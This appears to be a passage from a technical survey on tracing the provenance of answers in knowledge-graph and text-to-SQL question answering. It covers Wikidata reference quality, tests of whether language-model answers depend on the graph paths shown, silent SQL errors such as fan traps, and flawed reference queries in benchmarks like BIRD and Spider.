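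Much of the rise from 67% to 92% may come from how the researchers chose their samples. In the 2017 study, 512 of the references, a fifth of the sample, used the same link to a file of US census data. The link had started redirecting to a page without the data, so all 512 counted as irrelevant. Without them, the share of relevant references would have been well over 80%. The sample also left out two biology sites that accounted for 89% of the eligible links.

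A link checker that tested only whether a page loaded would have passed all 512 references that used the census link, because the address still worked. Bots often add references in large batches, which can repeat one bad link hundreds of times. In the 2017 study, 90% of the references added by people were relevant, compared with about 44% of those added by bots, although the bots' figure is 30% in one of the paper's tables.

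The later study's 92% relevance figure covers only pages that opened. If 87% of links work and 92% of those are relevant, roughly four in five links lead to a page that supports the statement. The 67% figure for authoritativeness gives all six languages equal weight. However, English sources, 91% of which were authoritative, make up the majority of Wikidata's references, while Japanese sources, 52% of which were authoritative, make up about 0.19%. An average weighted by each language's share of references would be much closer to the English figure.

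Amaral and colleagues judged 90% of references with a direct web address to be relevant, but only 26% of those that just named a source, such as a database or a book. To assess the latter, the researchers used the source's official website, where the worker might have had to search for the fact. Wikipedia imports were relevant most often, at 98%, and were the easiest to use. An editor who replaces a Wikipedia import with a more authoritative source may therefore make the statement harder to check.

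Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues automatically scored references in samples of Wikidata on 34 measures, and the samples averaged 0.58 out of 1. The references scored well on availability and accuracy but less well on completeness and verifiability. The average also includes measures such as whether a link uses an encrypted connection, so it doesn't mean that 58% of references support their statements.

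### Checking references automatically

About 68% of the direct links that Amaral and colleagues sampled returned JSON, a data format meant for software. JSON is tedious for people to read, but a script can easily check it by looking for the expected value in the right field. Such scripts confirmed 71% of the English references in the study but only 8% of the Dutch ones, most of which pointed to the websites of museums and other cultural institutions.

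To check a statement against ordinary prose, software has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the statement. Turning the statement from a triple into a sentence first helps. *WDV* (Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl, 2022) pairs about 7,600 Wikidata statements with machine-written sentences as a step towards such checks.

A language model can then compare the statement with the page. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) restricts the model to text supplied with the statement, so each verdict comes with a document the reader can open. In one test, the researchers chose five unsourced Wikidata statements about bioluminescence, including the claim that it is a kind of cell metabolism, and gave the model the matching Wikipedia article. This method can show that a source supports a statement, but not where the editor originally got it.

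Wikipedia's volunteers have built similar tools for the encyclopedia's own citations. One of them reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's developers track their work, that general-purpose language models usually do the job well and don't need to be very advanced. The volunteer based this on a collection of about 100 checks.

Amaral and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a reference was relevant without reading the page, from details such as the page's web address and the type of statement. The best model was right 94% of the time, but about 92% of the references were relevant, so labeling every one relevant would have been almost as accurate. Such a model might help editors decide which references to inspect first, but its prediction isn't evidence that a page supports a statement.

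### Graphs that a model extracts from text

Many graphs have no editors to add references. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use language models to build graphs from documents. The models may produce triples that the text doesn't support, and their output can change from one run to the next. But a model can also record the words it based each triple on, which gives readers a more precise source than a link to a whole page.

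El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, combine this idea with the provenance polynomials of the previous section. Their system builds a graph and answers questions in several steps:

1. A language model reads a passage and writes triples. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director", it can produce (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese).
2. For each triple, the model quotes the words behind the subject, relation and object. The word "nationality" doesn't appear in the example, so the model has inferred the relation from the rest of the sentence.
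3. A conventional program finds the exact position of each quotation in the passage. If it can't find one, it asks the model for a correction, and it never accepts an unmatched quotation as exact evidence.
4. The system stores each triple with an identifier and a link to its source text. If two passages yield the same triple, each occurrence keeps its own identifier.
5. The model translates the user's question into SPARQL, and a database engine runs the query. NPCS, the query-rewriting tool, adds the polynomial.

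For a question about the film *Kafr Kasem*, the engine returns "Lebanese" with a polynomial that multiplies two identifiers. In a demonstration, users can select either identifier to highlight the words it came from in the passage. They can also edit the query and see how the answer and its derivation change. The answer always comes from the database, and if the query finds nothing, the system doesn't fall back on text search or the model's own answer.

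El Amrani and Galárraga tested the system on 400 questions from two benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They call a trace complete if every identifier in the polynomial leads to a stored triple and to matching words in the source.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| The query ran | 200 | 198 |
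| It returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| The system recovered its provenance | 193 | 118 |
| The trace was complete | 193 | 118 |

Whenever the system recovered a provenance polynomial, the trace to the text was complete. Most failures on MuSiQue happened earlier, when 64 queries ran but returned no results. Another 16 returned an answer without usable provenance.

These numbers come from very favourable conditions. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the question, the expected answer and the benchmark's supporting evidence when it built each graph and wrote each query. It also worked only from passages the benchmark had marked as relevant, so the system never had to search for documents. El Amrani and Galárraga say the results don't establish how the system would perform on unseen questions. They cite an earlier system, KAG, which reportedly answered from its graph in only 34% of cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA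 and 18% on MuSiQue. KAG works differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the expected answers alone.

### Four cases from GraphRAGProv

A complete trace can still lead to evidence that doesn't support the answer. When asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from, the system correctly answered India, and the trace led to the word "Indian" at the recorded position. But in that sentence "Indian" describes the film, and the model had turned this into a fact about the director. A person who read the whole sentence could catch the error, which the software that located the quotation had no way to detect.

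In another case, the query was wrong even though the passages supported both statements it used. The question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating, and the answer, 1986, was correct. But neither statement established that Acornsoft had published *Labyrinth*, and the query didn't include that condition. Examining each statement separately would not reveal this error, so a reader also has to check whether the statements together answer the question.

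A query for the birth date of Aldobrandino's father returned no answer. The graph contained both the father and his date of birth, but under different identifiers, as if they belonged to two people. The query followed the first identifier and found no date there. El Amrani and Galárraga had no polynomial to follow, so they found the fault by inspecting the graph and the query directly. A why-not explanation would probably have pointed to a missing date of birth, and an editor who added one would have left the duplicate identifier in place.

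The last case concerned the source of the river that the Caledon flows into. The benchmark lists two passages as evidence, but the system's trace used only one. That passage contained both facts needed, so the derivation was sufficient. An automatic test that required both passages would have wrongly marked the trace as incomplete.

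## Does the answer really depend on the graph path shown?

In GraphRAGProv, a database engine computed every answer, so the derivation shown was the one that produced the answer. Many other systems that use knowledge graphs have a language model write the answer and show a path beside it. That path can exist in the graph, and even support the answer, without having influenced it.

### Three ways to pair an answer with a path

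Suppose a user asks where the operator of Riverside Plant is based. The answer path consists of s1, that Acme operates the plant, and s2, that Acme is based in Norway. A system could present "Norway" together with this path under any of three designs:

| Design | How the system gets "Norway" | What the design guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query result is the answer | An engine runs a query that matches s1 and s2. | The matched statements produced the result. | Whether the query fits the question |
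| A model reads paths, then answers | Software puts s1 and s2 in the prompt, and the model writes "Norway". | The model received these statements. | Whether the model used them |
| A model answers, then names statements | The model writes "Norway" and then lists s1 and s2. | Nothing, until someone looks the statements up. | Whether they exist, support the answer or had any part in it |

None of these designs guarantees that the statements are true. An executed query also offers less protection if a model puts the result into words, because the model can change the result when it does so.

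### Planning a path and reading it

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, trained a small language model to answer from paths. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes a few plans. Each plan is a sequence of relations with no names in it, such as "married to → father of" for the question "Who is the child of Alice?"
2. Software searches the graph for every chain that starts at Alice and follows those relations. It might find Alice → Bob → Charlie.
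3. The model reads the chains and writes an answer with an explanation.

The paper's example also shows how a real path can fail to support an answer. Bob could have had Charlie with someone else, so the two statements don't entail that Charlie is Alice's child.

Luo and colleagues describe the method with a formula in which q is the question, G the graph, z a plan and a the answer:

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(z | q) · P(a | q, z, G)

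The sum runs over all possible plans. P(z | q) is the probability that the model proposes plan z, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it gives answer a after reading the chains that the plan retrieved. If P(a | q, z, G) is the same for every plan, the answer doesn't depend on the path. The method doesn't rule this out for a particular question, because the model can still draw on its weights.

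The researchers trained the planning step on the shortest paths between the thing named in the question and the known answer, and treated all of these paths as equally valid plans. In the Riverside store, the route through the operator and the route through the owner both reach Norway in two links. The model would learn both as plans for a question about the operator, although only the route through the operator answers it.

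To measure how much the paths contributed, the researchers changed what the model received. They used WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about Freebase, a public knowledge graph that has since closed. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the system returned.

| What the model received | WebQSP | CWQ |
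|---|---|---|
| Paths from its own plans | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| No paths | 0.497 | 0.338 |
| Paths chosen at random | 0.352 | 0.376 |

Planned paths helped a lot, so the answers depended on them on average. But the model also answered many questions without any path, so a reader who sees one answer with a path beside it can't tell whether that answer depended on the path.

One of the paper's examples shows a model relying on more than its graph paths. The question was where the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series has its home stadium. The search returned two paths with identical relations, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer, and gave that path as its reason. Nothing in the paths favours one stadium over the other, so something else must have settled the choice, most likely what the model already knew about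 the team.

### A real path may be irrelevant or unused

A model that writes out a path in its own words can invent part of it. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prevented this by restricting what the model can write. The software collects every path within two links of the things named in the question and stores them in a trie, a tree in which paths that begin the same way share a branch. As the model writes a path, the software blocks any word or part of a word that doesn't continue a stored path. After "Riverside Plant → operated by →", for example, the model could write only "Acme".

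In the formula for this process, w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive pieces of text in the path:

P(path, a | q) = [Π P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)] · P(a | q, path)

C is 1 if a piece continues a stored path and 0 if it doesn't, so an invented path has a probability of zero. But C applies only inside the square brackets. Once the path is complete, the software lifts the restriction and the model writes a candidate answer. The system generates ten paths with candidate answers. A second, general-purpose model then reads them and writes the final answer, again without restriction.

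The paper calls reasoning faithful if the path exists in the graph. By that definition, 100% of the system's correct answers had faithful reasoning, which the restriction makes inevitable. When the restriction was removed, accuracy fell noticeably on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ, where only 48.1% of the correct answers now came with a path that existed. Without the restriction, the model had no connection to the graph, so it was writing both paths and answers from its weights.

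In one example, about the American football player JaMarcus Russell, the model without the restriction wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so it evidently hadn't taken the answer from the path. With the restriction on, the path and the answer both gave Mobile. That match doesn't show that the path produced the answer, because the same model had already reached the same answer after writing a path that contradicted it.

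Paths that exist can also be irrelevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a real path from her government position to its jurisdiction and answered "Queensland" instead of the electoral district of South Brisbane. In another case, the graph had no statement about who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, and the system answered "Ken Barlow". Restricting a model to stored paths doesn't help when none of them contains the answer, because the model can still follow a path that leads somewhere else.

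The model that writes the final answer also makes a large difference. When Luo and colleagues removed it and used the candidate answers directly, F1 fell from 0.732 to 0.570 on WebQSP and from 0.609 to 0.394 on CWQ. The model was discarding many wrong candidates, but a reader can't tell from the ten paths alone how it decided which ones to discard.

### When the graph runs out

Some systems deliberately use the model's knowledge to fill gaps in the graph. *Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that first looks for paths connecting everything named in the question. After each search, a model judges whether the paths are sufficient. If they aren't, the model predicts possible answers and the software looks for paths that include them. As a last resort, the model combines the paths with its own knowledge to answer.

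Tan and colleagues sorted the system's correct answers by the source of their evidence. In up to 14% of them, the paths didn't reach the answer and the model supplied the rest. In up to another 9%, the model produced an answer from its training and then used the graph to check it. These are the highest figures across three question sets and two versions of the system. They cover only correct answers, and the shares could be different for wrong ones.

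A graph path may strongly support an answer that the model guessed first, but the answer didn't come from that path. A search for paths that include the guess is also more likely to find evidence for it than for rival answers. Tan and colleagues attribute the remaining answers to the graph alone, but some of these may not depend on it either, because a model wrote them too and may have been able to produce some of them without it.

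The researchers also compared the system's paths with the benchmark's own queries. On WebQSP, about 60% of correct answers had a path containing every relation in the benchmark's query. Tan and colleagues regard paths with little overlap as evidence that the system can find new routes to an answer. Some are probably legitimate alternatives, as when a graph records a marriage from both sides. Others may reach the right answer by coincidence, like the route through the owner of Riverside Plant, and the amount of overlap can't distinguish the two.

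### Scoring the route to an answer

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, propose a score for how much a system relies on the graph. Their own system answers questions such as "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" A model chooses relations that lead from the award to the actors and then to the directors, then chooses another relation, nationality, to test the directors. The system combines both parts into a SPARQL query, which returns only directors whom the graph records as American. Liu and colleagues contrast this with systems that find the directors in the graph but leave the nationality test to the model, which might wrongly keep Tom Hooper, who is British.

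If the system can't build the nationality test, a model filters the list of directors from its own knowledge. If it can't find the directors either, the model answers the whole question unaided. The Knowledge Grounded Rate assigns a weight to each outcome:

| State | Where the final answer comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | Entirely from running queries on the graph | 1 |
| Synthesis | Partly from the graph, with the model deciding the rest | 0.5 |
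| Parametric | Entirely from the model's weights | 0 |

The rate is the average weight over all questions. If 60 of 100 answers are structured, 20 are synthesis and 20 are parametric, the rate is (60 + 10 + 0)/100 = 0.70. A system with 40 structured answers and 60 synthesis answers would also score 0.70, so an auditor would learn more from the three counts than from the rate.

Liu and colleagues compared their system with two earlier ones, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, in which a model explores the graph step by step. All three used GPT-4.1-mini. Plan-on-Graph is a different system from Paths-over-Graph, though both are abbreviated PoG.

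| System | F1 on WebQSP | Grounded rate on WebQSP | F1 on CWQ | Grounded rate on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.477 | 0 | 0.321 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.412 | 0.303 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.422 | 0.371 |
| Chain-of-Relations | 0.780 | 0.904 | 0.578 | 0.691 |

Most CWQ questions include a condition like "American". Removing the part of the system that turns such conditions into queries lowered its rate on CWQ from 0.691 to 0.498, but F1 only from 0.578 to 0.520. Many answers therefore stayed correct when the model did the last step instead. On 500 questions with conditions, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised the rate from 0.619 to 0.773.

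A structured answer from Chain-of-Relations does depend on the graph, because an engine computed the answer, but it can still be wrong if the model picked the wrong relations. The score is based on the route the system took, and nobody altered a path to see whether the answer changed. The lack of such a test matters more for systems in which a model reads the paths and draws the conclusion, because a log can show that the system retrieved sufficient evidence but not that the model relied on it.

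Liu and colleagues multiply the Knowledge Grounded Rate by F1 to get a combined score, which is 0.691 × 0.578 = 0.399 for their system on CWQ. This score can hide the fact that a system's correct answers don't come from the graph. If half of a system's answers are correct and half come from the graph, the combined score is 0.25 whether the correct answers come from the graph or from the model's weights.

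### Taking the path away

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) changed the evidence given to the models. He ran 16 experiments on 125 questions about Wikidata, with 30,841 trials across six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each question came with a correct SPARQL query, which Canedo used to identify the answer path. He usually gave the models 50 triples, consisting of the path and other facts about nearby entities.

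He used two main prompts. The permissive one told the model to combine the facts with its own knowledge, and the strict one told it to answer only from the facts and list the ones it used. He removed the path by replacing all the triples with those from a different question. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match the expected ones.

| Prompt | Correct triples | Another question's triples | No triples |
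|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.627 | 0.231 | 0.299, with a different prompt |
| Strict | 0.579 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

With the permissive prompt, the models' score fell by nearly two-thirds, to 0.231, when they lost the path. Almost all of the remaining score came from questions they could already answer without a graph. With the wrong triples, they scored 0.551 on those questions and 0.006 on the rest. So how much an answer depends on the path varies with what the model already knows. Wikidata covers many famous people and places, so results from it may understate how much a model would need the path in a company's private graph.

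The score was 0.231 with wrong triples and 0.299 with none, but the difference could be due to the wording of the prompts. The 0.299 comes from a third prompt, which only asked the model to answer to the best of its knowledge, so Canedo warns against concluding that wrong triples stop a model from using what it knows. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the wrong triples than with none.

He had made a similar mistake in an earlier comparison, which used the strict prompt with the graph and a freer one without it. That comparison seemed to show that graphs made answers to complex questions worse. When he used the strict prompt for both, the graph helped with questions that needed up to three relations, and the result for four was inconclusive. He withdrew the original finding.

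Another experiment kept the answer path and replaced the triples around it with irrelevant ones. F1 changed by 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The result was similar for 48 questions that the models couldn't answer unaided, so their own knowledge doesn't explain the small change. Together, the two experiments suggest that the answers depended on the path and not on the surrounding triples, which is some justification for showing readers only the path.

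Canedo notes limits to both results. The experiment with irrelevant triples used only four of the models and the strict prompt. Because paths averaged 23 of the 50 triples, it replaced only about half of the material. The wrong-triples experiment both removed useful evidence and added unrelated evidence, so it can't separate their effects. It also compared a complete path with no path, but didn't test a path missing one statement. Neither experiment used retrieval software, which might fail in other ways.

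The "correct" triples didn't always contain the full answer either. Of 117 questions whose answers could appear in a graph, only 92 had every answer among their triples. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the triples were about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A right answer to that question would have had to come from the model's weights, but it would still have counted as an answer given with the correct graph.

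Removing a graph doesn't always lower the score. *OntoKG-EQ*, by Nasir and colleagues, cites an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system) by Ahmad and Khan. Without graph retrieval, the system kept its lexical accuracy, or how well its wording matched the expected answers, but lost its traceable evidence. The graph was still useful for checking answers. But if a system's wording is equally good without the evidence, readers have little reason to assume that the evidence produced the wording.

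### Statements that a model cites

A model can also name its own evidence. In KaLMA, a task proposed in 2023, a model must cite knowledge-graph triples in its answer and mark any claim that needs a fact the graph lacks. The evaluation measures whether the citations are correct and fit the text, so it tests whether the triples support the answer. A model could score well by answering from its weights and choosing suitable triples.

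Canedo's strict prompt asked the model to give its answer first and list its evidence below. The list therefore could not have influenced the answer, although the model could have used the same triples when it read the prompt. On average, 85% of the cited triples matched triples in the prompt. Canedo calls this measure evidence faithfulness, but it shows only that the model cited triples it had been given. Some mismatches may be scoring errors. His software at first gave no credit for correct citations in one of the seven formats he tested, and fixing this raised that format's score from 0.686 to 0.839.

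Accurate answers and accurate citations didn't always go together. Turtle, a standard way of writing RDF, had the highest F1 of the seven formats but the lowest share of matching citations, at 0.796. Asking for the evidence before the answer raised that share by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021. Putting the evidence first allows it to influence the answer but doesn't prove that it did.

### Testing a single answer

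Averages over many questions can't settle whether one particular answer depended on its path. The practical way to find out is to change the path and run the model again, as Abbas and colleagues did with retrieved text. For the question about the plant's operator, the test could go like this:

1. Save the exact prompt, the model version and its settings, and run the prompt several times unchanged to see how much the answer varies.
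2. Change s2 so that Acme is based in Denmark, wherever the prompt mentions it, and run it again.
3. Restore s2, then remove it and run the prompt once more.
4. As a control, change a statement that has nothing to do with the question.

If the answer becomes "Denmark" at step 2 and doesn't change at step 4, it depends on s2. If it remains "Norway", the model may have answered from its weights or from a clue still in the prompt, such as Acme's Oslo address. It may also have used another path. For example, if s3 and s4 are in the prompt, the model could have wrongly answered from the owner, Borea, which is also based in Norway.

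Alternative paths complicate testing even when the model does everything right. The original Riverside question, about companies that operate or own the plant, has the polynomial s1·s2 + s3·s4, so Norway is still an answer without s1. A tester who removed only s1 could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the graph. The polynomial shows which statements to remove together, such as s1 and s3, so that no derivation remains. The tester can also use it to determine what an engine would return after each change and compare that with the model's answer.

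The instruction in the prompt can mislead in the opposite direction. With no facts supplied, Canedo's models scored 0.035 under the strict prompt but 0.299 when he let them answer freely, so the strict prompt was suppressing answers they could give from memory. If a model told to use only the supplied facts replies that it can't answer once s2 is removed, it may have needed s2 to produce the answer, or it may have had the answer in memory and been following the instruction not to use it. Replacing a statement is more informative than removing it, because the answer "Denmark" can hardly have come from the model's memory of Acme.

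But the replacement has to be believable, as the false dates in the test by Abbas and colleagues showed. A model that rejects "Acme, based in, Atlantis" might still have relied on the original statement. The tester also has to score the answers consistently. When Canedo compared his strict and permissive prompts with the correct triples present, one way of extracting answers favoured the permissive prompt and another favoured the strict one, even though both were applied to the same replies.

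What the test shows also depends on how much of the system the tester reruns. Changing s2 in the saved prompt and rerunning only the final model shows whether that model uses the statement. To find out whether an editor's correction would affect the answer, the tester can change s2 in the graph and rerun everything. But the search might then retrieve different paths, so a new answer wouldn't prove that the model had relied on s2 the first time.

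Even a well-designed test can't fully reconstruct the original run. If the model had learned in training that Acme was Norwegian and s2 also said so, either source was enough to produce "Norway". If the answer switches to "Denmark" after the change, the tester learns that the path can override what the model learned in training, but not which source it used when the two agreed.

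## How can a query run correctly and still give the wrong answer?

A silent error occurs when a query runs and returns a plausible result that does not answer the question asked, as with the earlier query that looked up the owner of Riverside Plant instead of its operator.

Suppose a company has two orders. Order A is worth 100 and went out in two shipments, and order B is worth 50 and went out in one. A manager asks for the total value of the orders that have shipped, and a model writes:

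```
SELECT SUM(o.value)
FROM orders o JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.id
```

The join pairs each order with each of its shipments:

| Order | Value | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | h1 |
| A | 100 | h2 |
| B | 50 | h3 |

The engine adds the values and returns 250, although the right answer is 150. The provenance of the total is (a·h1)⋆100 + (a·h2)⋆100 + (b·h3)⋆50, where a and b stand for the two orders and h1, h2 and h3 for the shipments. Every order and shipment in that formula is real, and the arithmetic is correct.

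*Grain Theory* (2026) calls this a fan trap. The grain of a table is what one row stands for, and the join changed it from an order to a shipment, so A's value appears twice. Software can detect the trap without looking at any data, because the database's schema (its description of tables and keys) shows that one order can have several shipments. The remedy is to bring each table to the right grain before joining. Here, a correct query can check whether an order has a shipment without creating a row for each one:

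```
SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders
WHERE id IN (SELECT order_id FROM shipments)
```

Using `SUM(DISTINCT o.value)` in the original query also returns 150, but only because the two orders have different values. With a third shipped order worth 50, it would still return 150 instead of 200.

### Which errors show up in the rows?

Errors that stop a query from running are easier to deal with because the engine returns a message and the model can try again. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that such retries don't fix queries that run but confuse two columns with similar names. In *TAHOE*, Chen, Song and Li (2026) gave a model hints drawn from its past mistakes on 113 questions. Snowflake, a commercial database, then accepted every query the model wrote for those same questions, but only 79.4% of those queries gave the right result.

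A reader can learn more about some silent errors than others from the rows behind a result. Some of the examples below come from *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), which classifies errors in business reporting, and from *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026). Others are mistakes in human-written queries, reported in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

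| Error | Example | What the contributing rows show |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated rows | The query adds an order's value once per shipment. | Order A appears twice, if the display keeps repeats. |
| Missing filter | Revenue from paying customers includes warranty repairs. | The warranty repairs are there, if the display includes the type of work. |
| Wrong join | The query links a forum post to the people who edited it instead of its owner. | The people are real, and the mistake is visible only if the reader can see which link the query used. |
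| Wrong column | For enrolment in grades 1 to 12, the query uses a column that includes kindergarten. | The schools are the right ones, and only the column's meaning is wrong. |
| Null values | A filter for orders that aren't cancelled drops an order with no recorded status. | The dropped order isn't among them. |
| Term with several meanings | "Sales by region" uses the store's region when the user meant the customer's. | Every row is correct under one of the meanings. |

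The null error occurs because SQL treats a comparison with null, its marker for a missing value, as neither true nor false. A query with the condition `status <> 'cancelled'` therefore leaves out an order whose status is null, even if nobody cancelled it.

Row-level provenance makes it easy to spot rows that shouldn't have counted, but it can't show rows that the query wrongly left out. A why-not explanation could, but only if the reader already suspects that something is missing. *SQLens* (2025) gives an example of a query that returns 0 when the right answer is 26. A count of 0 has no contributing rows to inspect.

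*I-Rex* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what row-level tracing can do under good conditions. Its debugger lets a user select a result and trace it back through each stage of the query. In the paper's example, each time drinkers visit a bar, they buy every beer they like, plus any beer that costs $2 or less. A query gives the weekly revenue of a bar called Edge as $38.50, which looks too high to a user who knows the data.

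The trace divides the total into four contributions. One is $16, for Ben buying a $4 Amstel on each of his four weekly visits. Ben doesn't like Amstel, so the user opens the condition that admitted this row and finds that it tests whether Ben likes any beer, not whether he likes Amstel. Correcting the condition removes the $16 and leaves $22.50. To find the error, the user needed a reason to doubt the total, the rows behind it, the amount each row contributed and the condition that admitted it.

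### Different queries can return the same result

Benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD measure how often models write correct queries. Each contains questions, databases and a human-written reference query for every question. The usual test, execution accuracy, runs the model's query and the reference query on one database and counts the model's query as correct if the results match.

If every order in a benchmark's database had exactly one shipment, the faulty query from the start of this section would pass. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle*, found similar coincidences in the Spider benchmark. The reference queries for 688 pairs of different questions returned identical results on the database supplied with the benchmark. On a suite of databases designed to expose differences, only three of those pairs still returned identical results on every database. They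 also made small changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition, and kept the 832 altered queries that gave a different result from the original on at least one database in the suite. Of these, 7.0% would have passed a test that used only the supplied database.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a very small database on which two given queries return different results. It treats the database's cells as unknowns and uses a solver to find their values. For example, a single row with an id of 2 is enough to distinguish the conditions `id > 1` and `id > 2`. The search covers tables of up to five rows and typically takes a few seconds when it succeeds.

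The researchers applied this to ten systems on BIRD. The top system's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, dropping it to fourth place. Not all of the newly rejected queries were wrong. In a sample of 50 that the researchers checked by hand, the model's query was at fault in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in most of the rest.

One of those reference queries was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a blood test. It should have excluded results recorded as "-" or "+-", but its condition was `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database engine treats `'+-'` on its own as a condition that is always false, so the query still counts patients with "+-" as abnormal. On BIRD's database, this query and a correct one return the same date of birth.

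### When the reference query is wrong

Jin and colleagues examined how common such mistakes are, in three stages:

1. An AI agent reviewed each question and its reference query. It ran its own queries on the database to test particular points, such as whether a column contained duplicates, and wrote a report.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every case the agent flagged. All four discussed any disagreements.
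3. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors from an earlier audit.

They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark based on business databases, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%). More than half of the faulty questions in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. Four of the Spider 2.0-Snow queries had the same fault as the shipments query, a join or similar operation that multiplied rows.

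An annotation error doesn't always mean that the reference query gives a wrong answer, because Jin and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions. Their random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's larger development set is a better guide to how often the reference query is wrong. They corrected 48 of the 100, and 41 of those needed a change to the reference query.

They then ran 16 systems on the sample before and after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. GSR's score improved slightly, but it fell nine places because other systems improved much more. The corrected ranking correlated only weakly with the original one, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical order. The corrected ranking isn't definitive either, because with only 100 questions, a few changed verdicts can move a system several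 places.

CHESS's score rose partly because some reference queries had left out `DISTINCT` when counting, so the benchmark had marked its correct queries wrong. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two questions because its queries contained the same mistake as the reference queries. A benchmark score can therefore be too low or too high. It is most misleading about silent errors when the model's query and the reference contain the same mistake, because the benchmark then counts the error as a success.

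Testing on many databases doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues had two SQL experts judge answers from two models without knowing how the tests had scored them. The experts said that 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed the whole suite were wrong. They found nothing wrong with most of the answers that failed it.

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that questions from real users don't come with a reference query, so a deployed system needs another way to guard against wrong answers.

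### Comparing an explanation with the question

One defence is to turn the provenance into an explanation and compare that with the question. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations*, built a system called CycleSQL that does this automatically:

1. It rewrites the model's query to retrieve the rows behind a result, removing any totals so that the individual rows are visible.
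2. It labels those rows with the conditions and calculations in the query.
3. Fixed rules turn the labelled rows into an explanation in English.
4. A small trained model judges whether the explanation fits the question. If it doesn't, CycleSQL tries the next query that the original model proposed.

In one example, a user wants the flight numbers of all flights on an Airbus A340-300, but the model writes a query that counts the flights. The explanation gives a total of 2 flights, which doesn't fit a request for a list, so CycleSQL can reject the query.

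For one of the best models in the study, CycleSQL raised accuracy on Spider's validation set from 79.4% to 82.0%. A perfect judge in step 4 would have raised it to 86.9%. For the remaining questions, none of the model's proposed queries was correct. If CycleSQL rejects every query, it returns the model's first choice rather than refusing to answer.

An explanation of a query can also omit the detail that would reveal the error. Asked how many friends Kyle has, a model joined a table of friendships on `friend_id` instead of `student_id`. CycleSQL produced the same explanation for the wrong query and the right one because its rules didn't describe which columns the join used. When a query returns no rows, CycleSQL describes only the query.

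### Databases that separate rival queries

Test databases can also catch errors before a user sees them, if their designers know what to vary. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) changes a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In the orders example, a tester could split order B into two shipments. The correct query would still return 150, but the faulty one would go from 250 to 300. A tester who knows that splitting a shipment doesn't change an order's value can spot the error without a reference query.

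Ai wrote nine queries with deliberate errors of this kind, and the altered databases changed the results of eight. This method finds only mistakes someone has thought to test for. Jin and colleagues used a similar approach for a question about the slowest third lap in a motor race. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00.365" before "2:00.000" because 1 comes before 2. They added a lap of just over 11 minutes to the database so that queries with this fault would fail.

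A system can also have a model write many queries for the same question and check whether they agree. Liu and colleagues tested a system that writes 50 queries, groups those with the same result, and answers from the largest group only if it is large enough. They set the threshold so that the system should give wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. When they used only the supplied database to group the queries and set the threshold, the experts judged that the two models they checked gave wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions. Using the whole suite for both steps reduced the risk of wrong answers, but the share of questions answered fell by about 14 to 18 percentage points for three of the four models tested.

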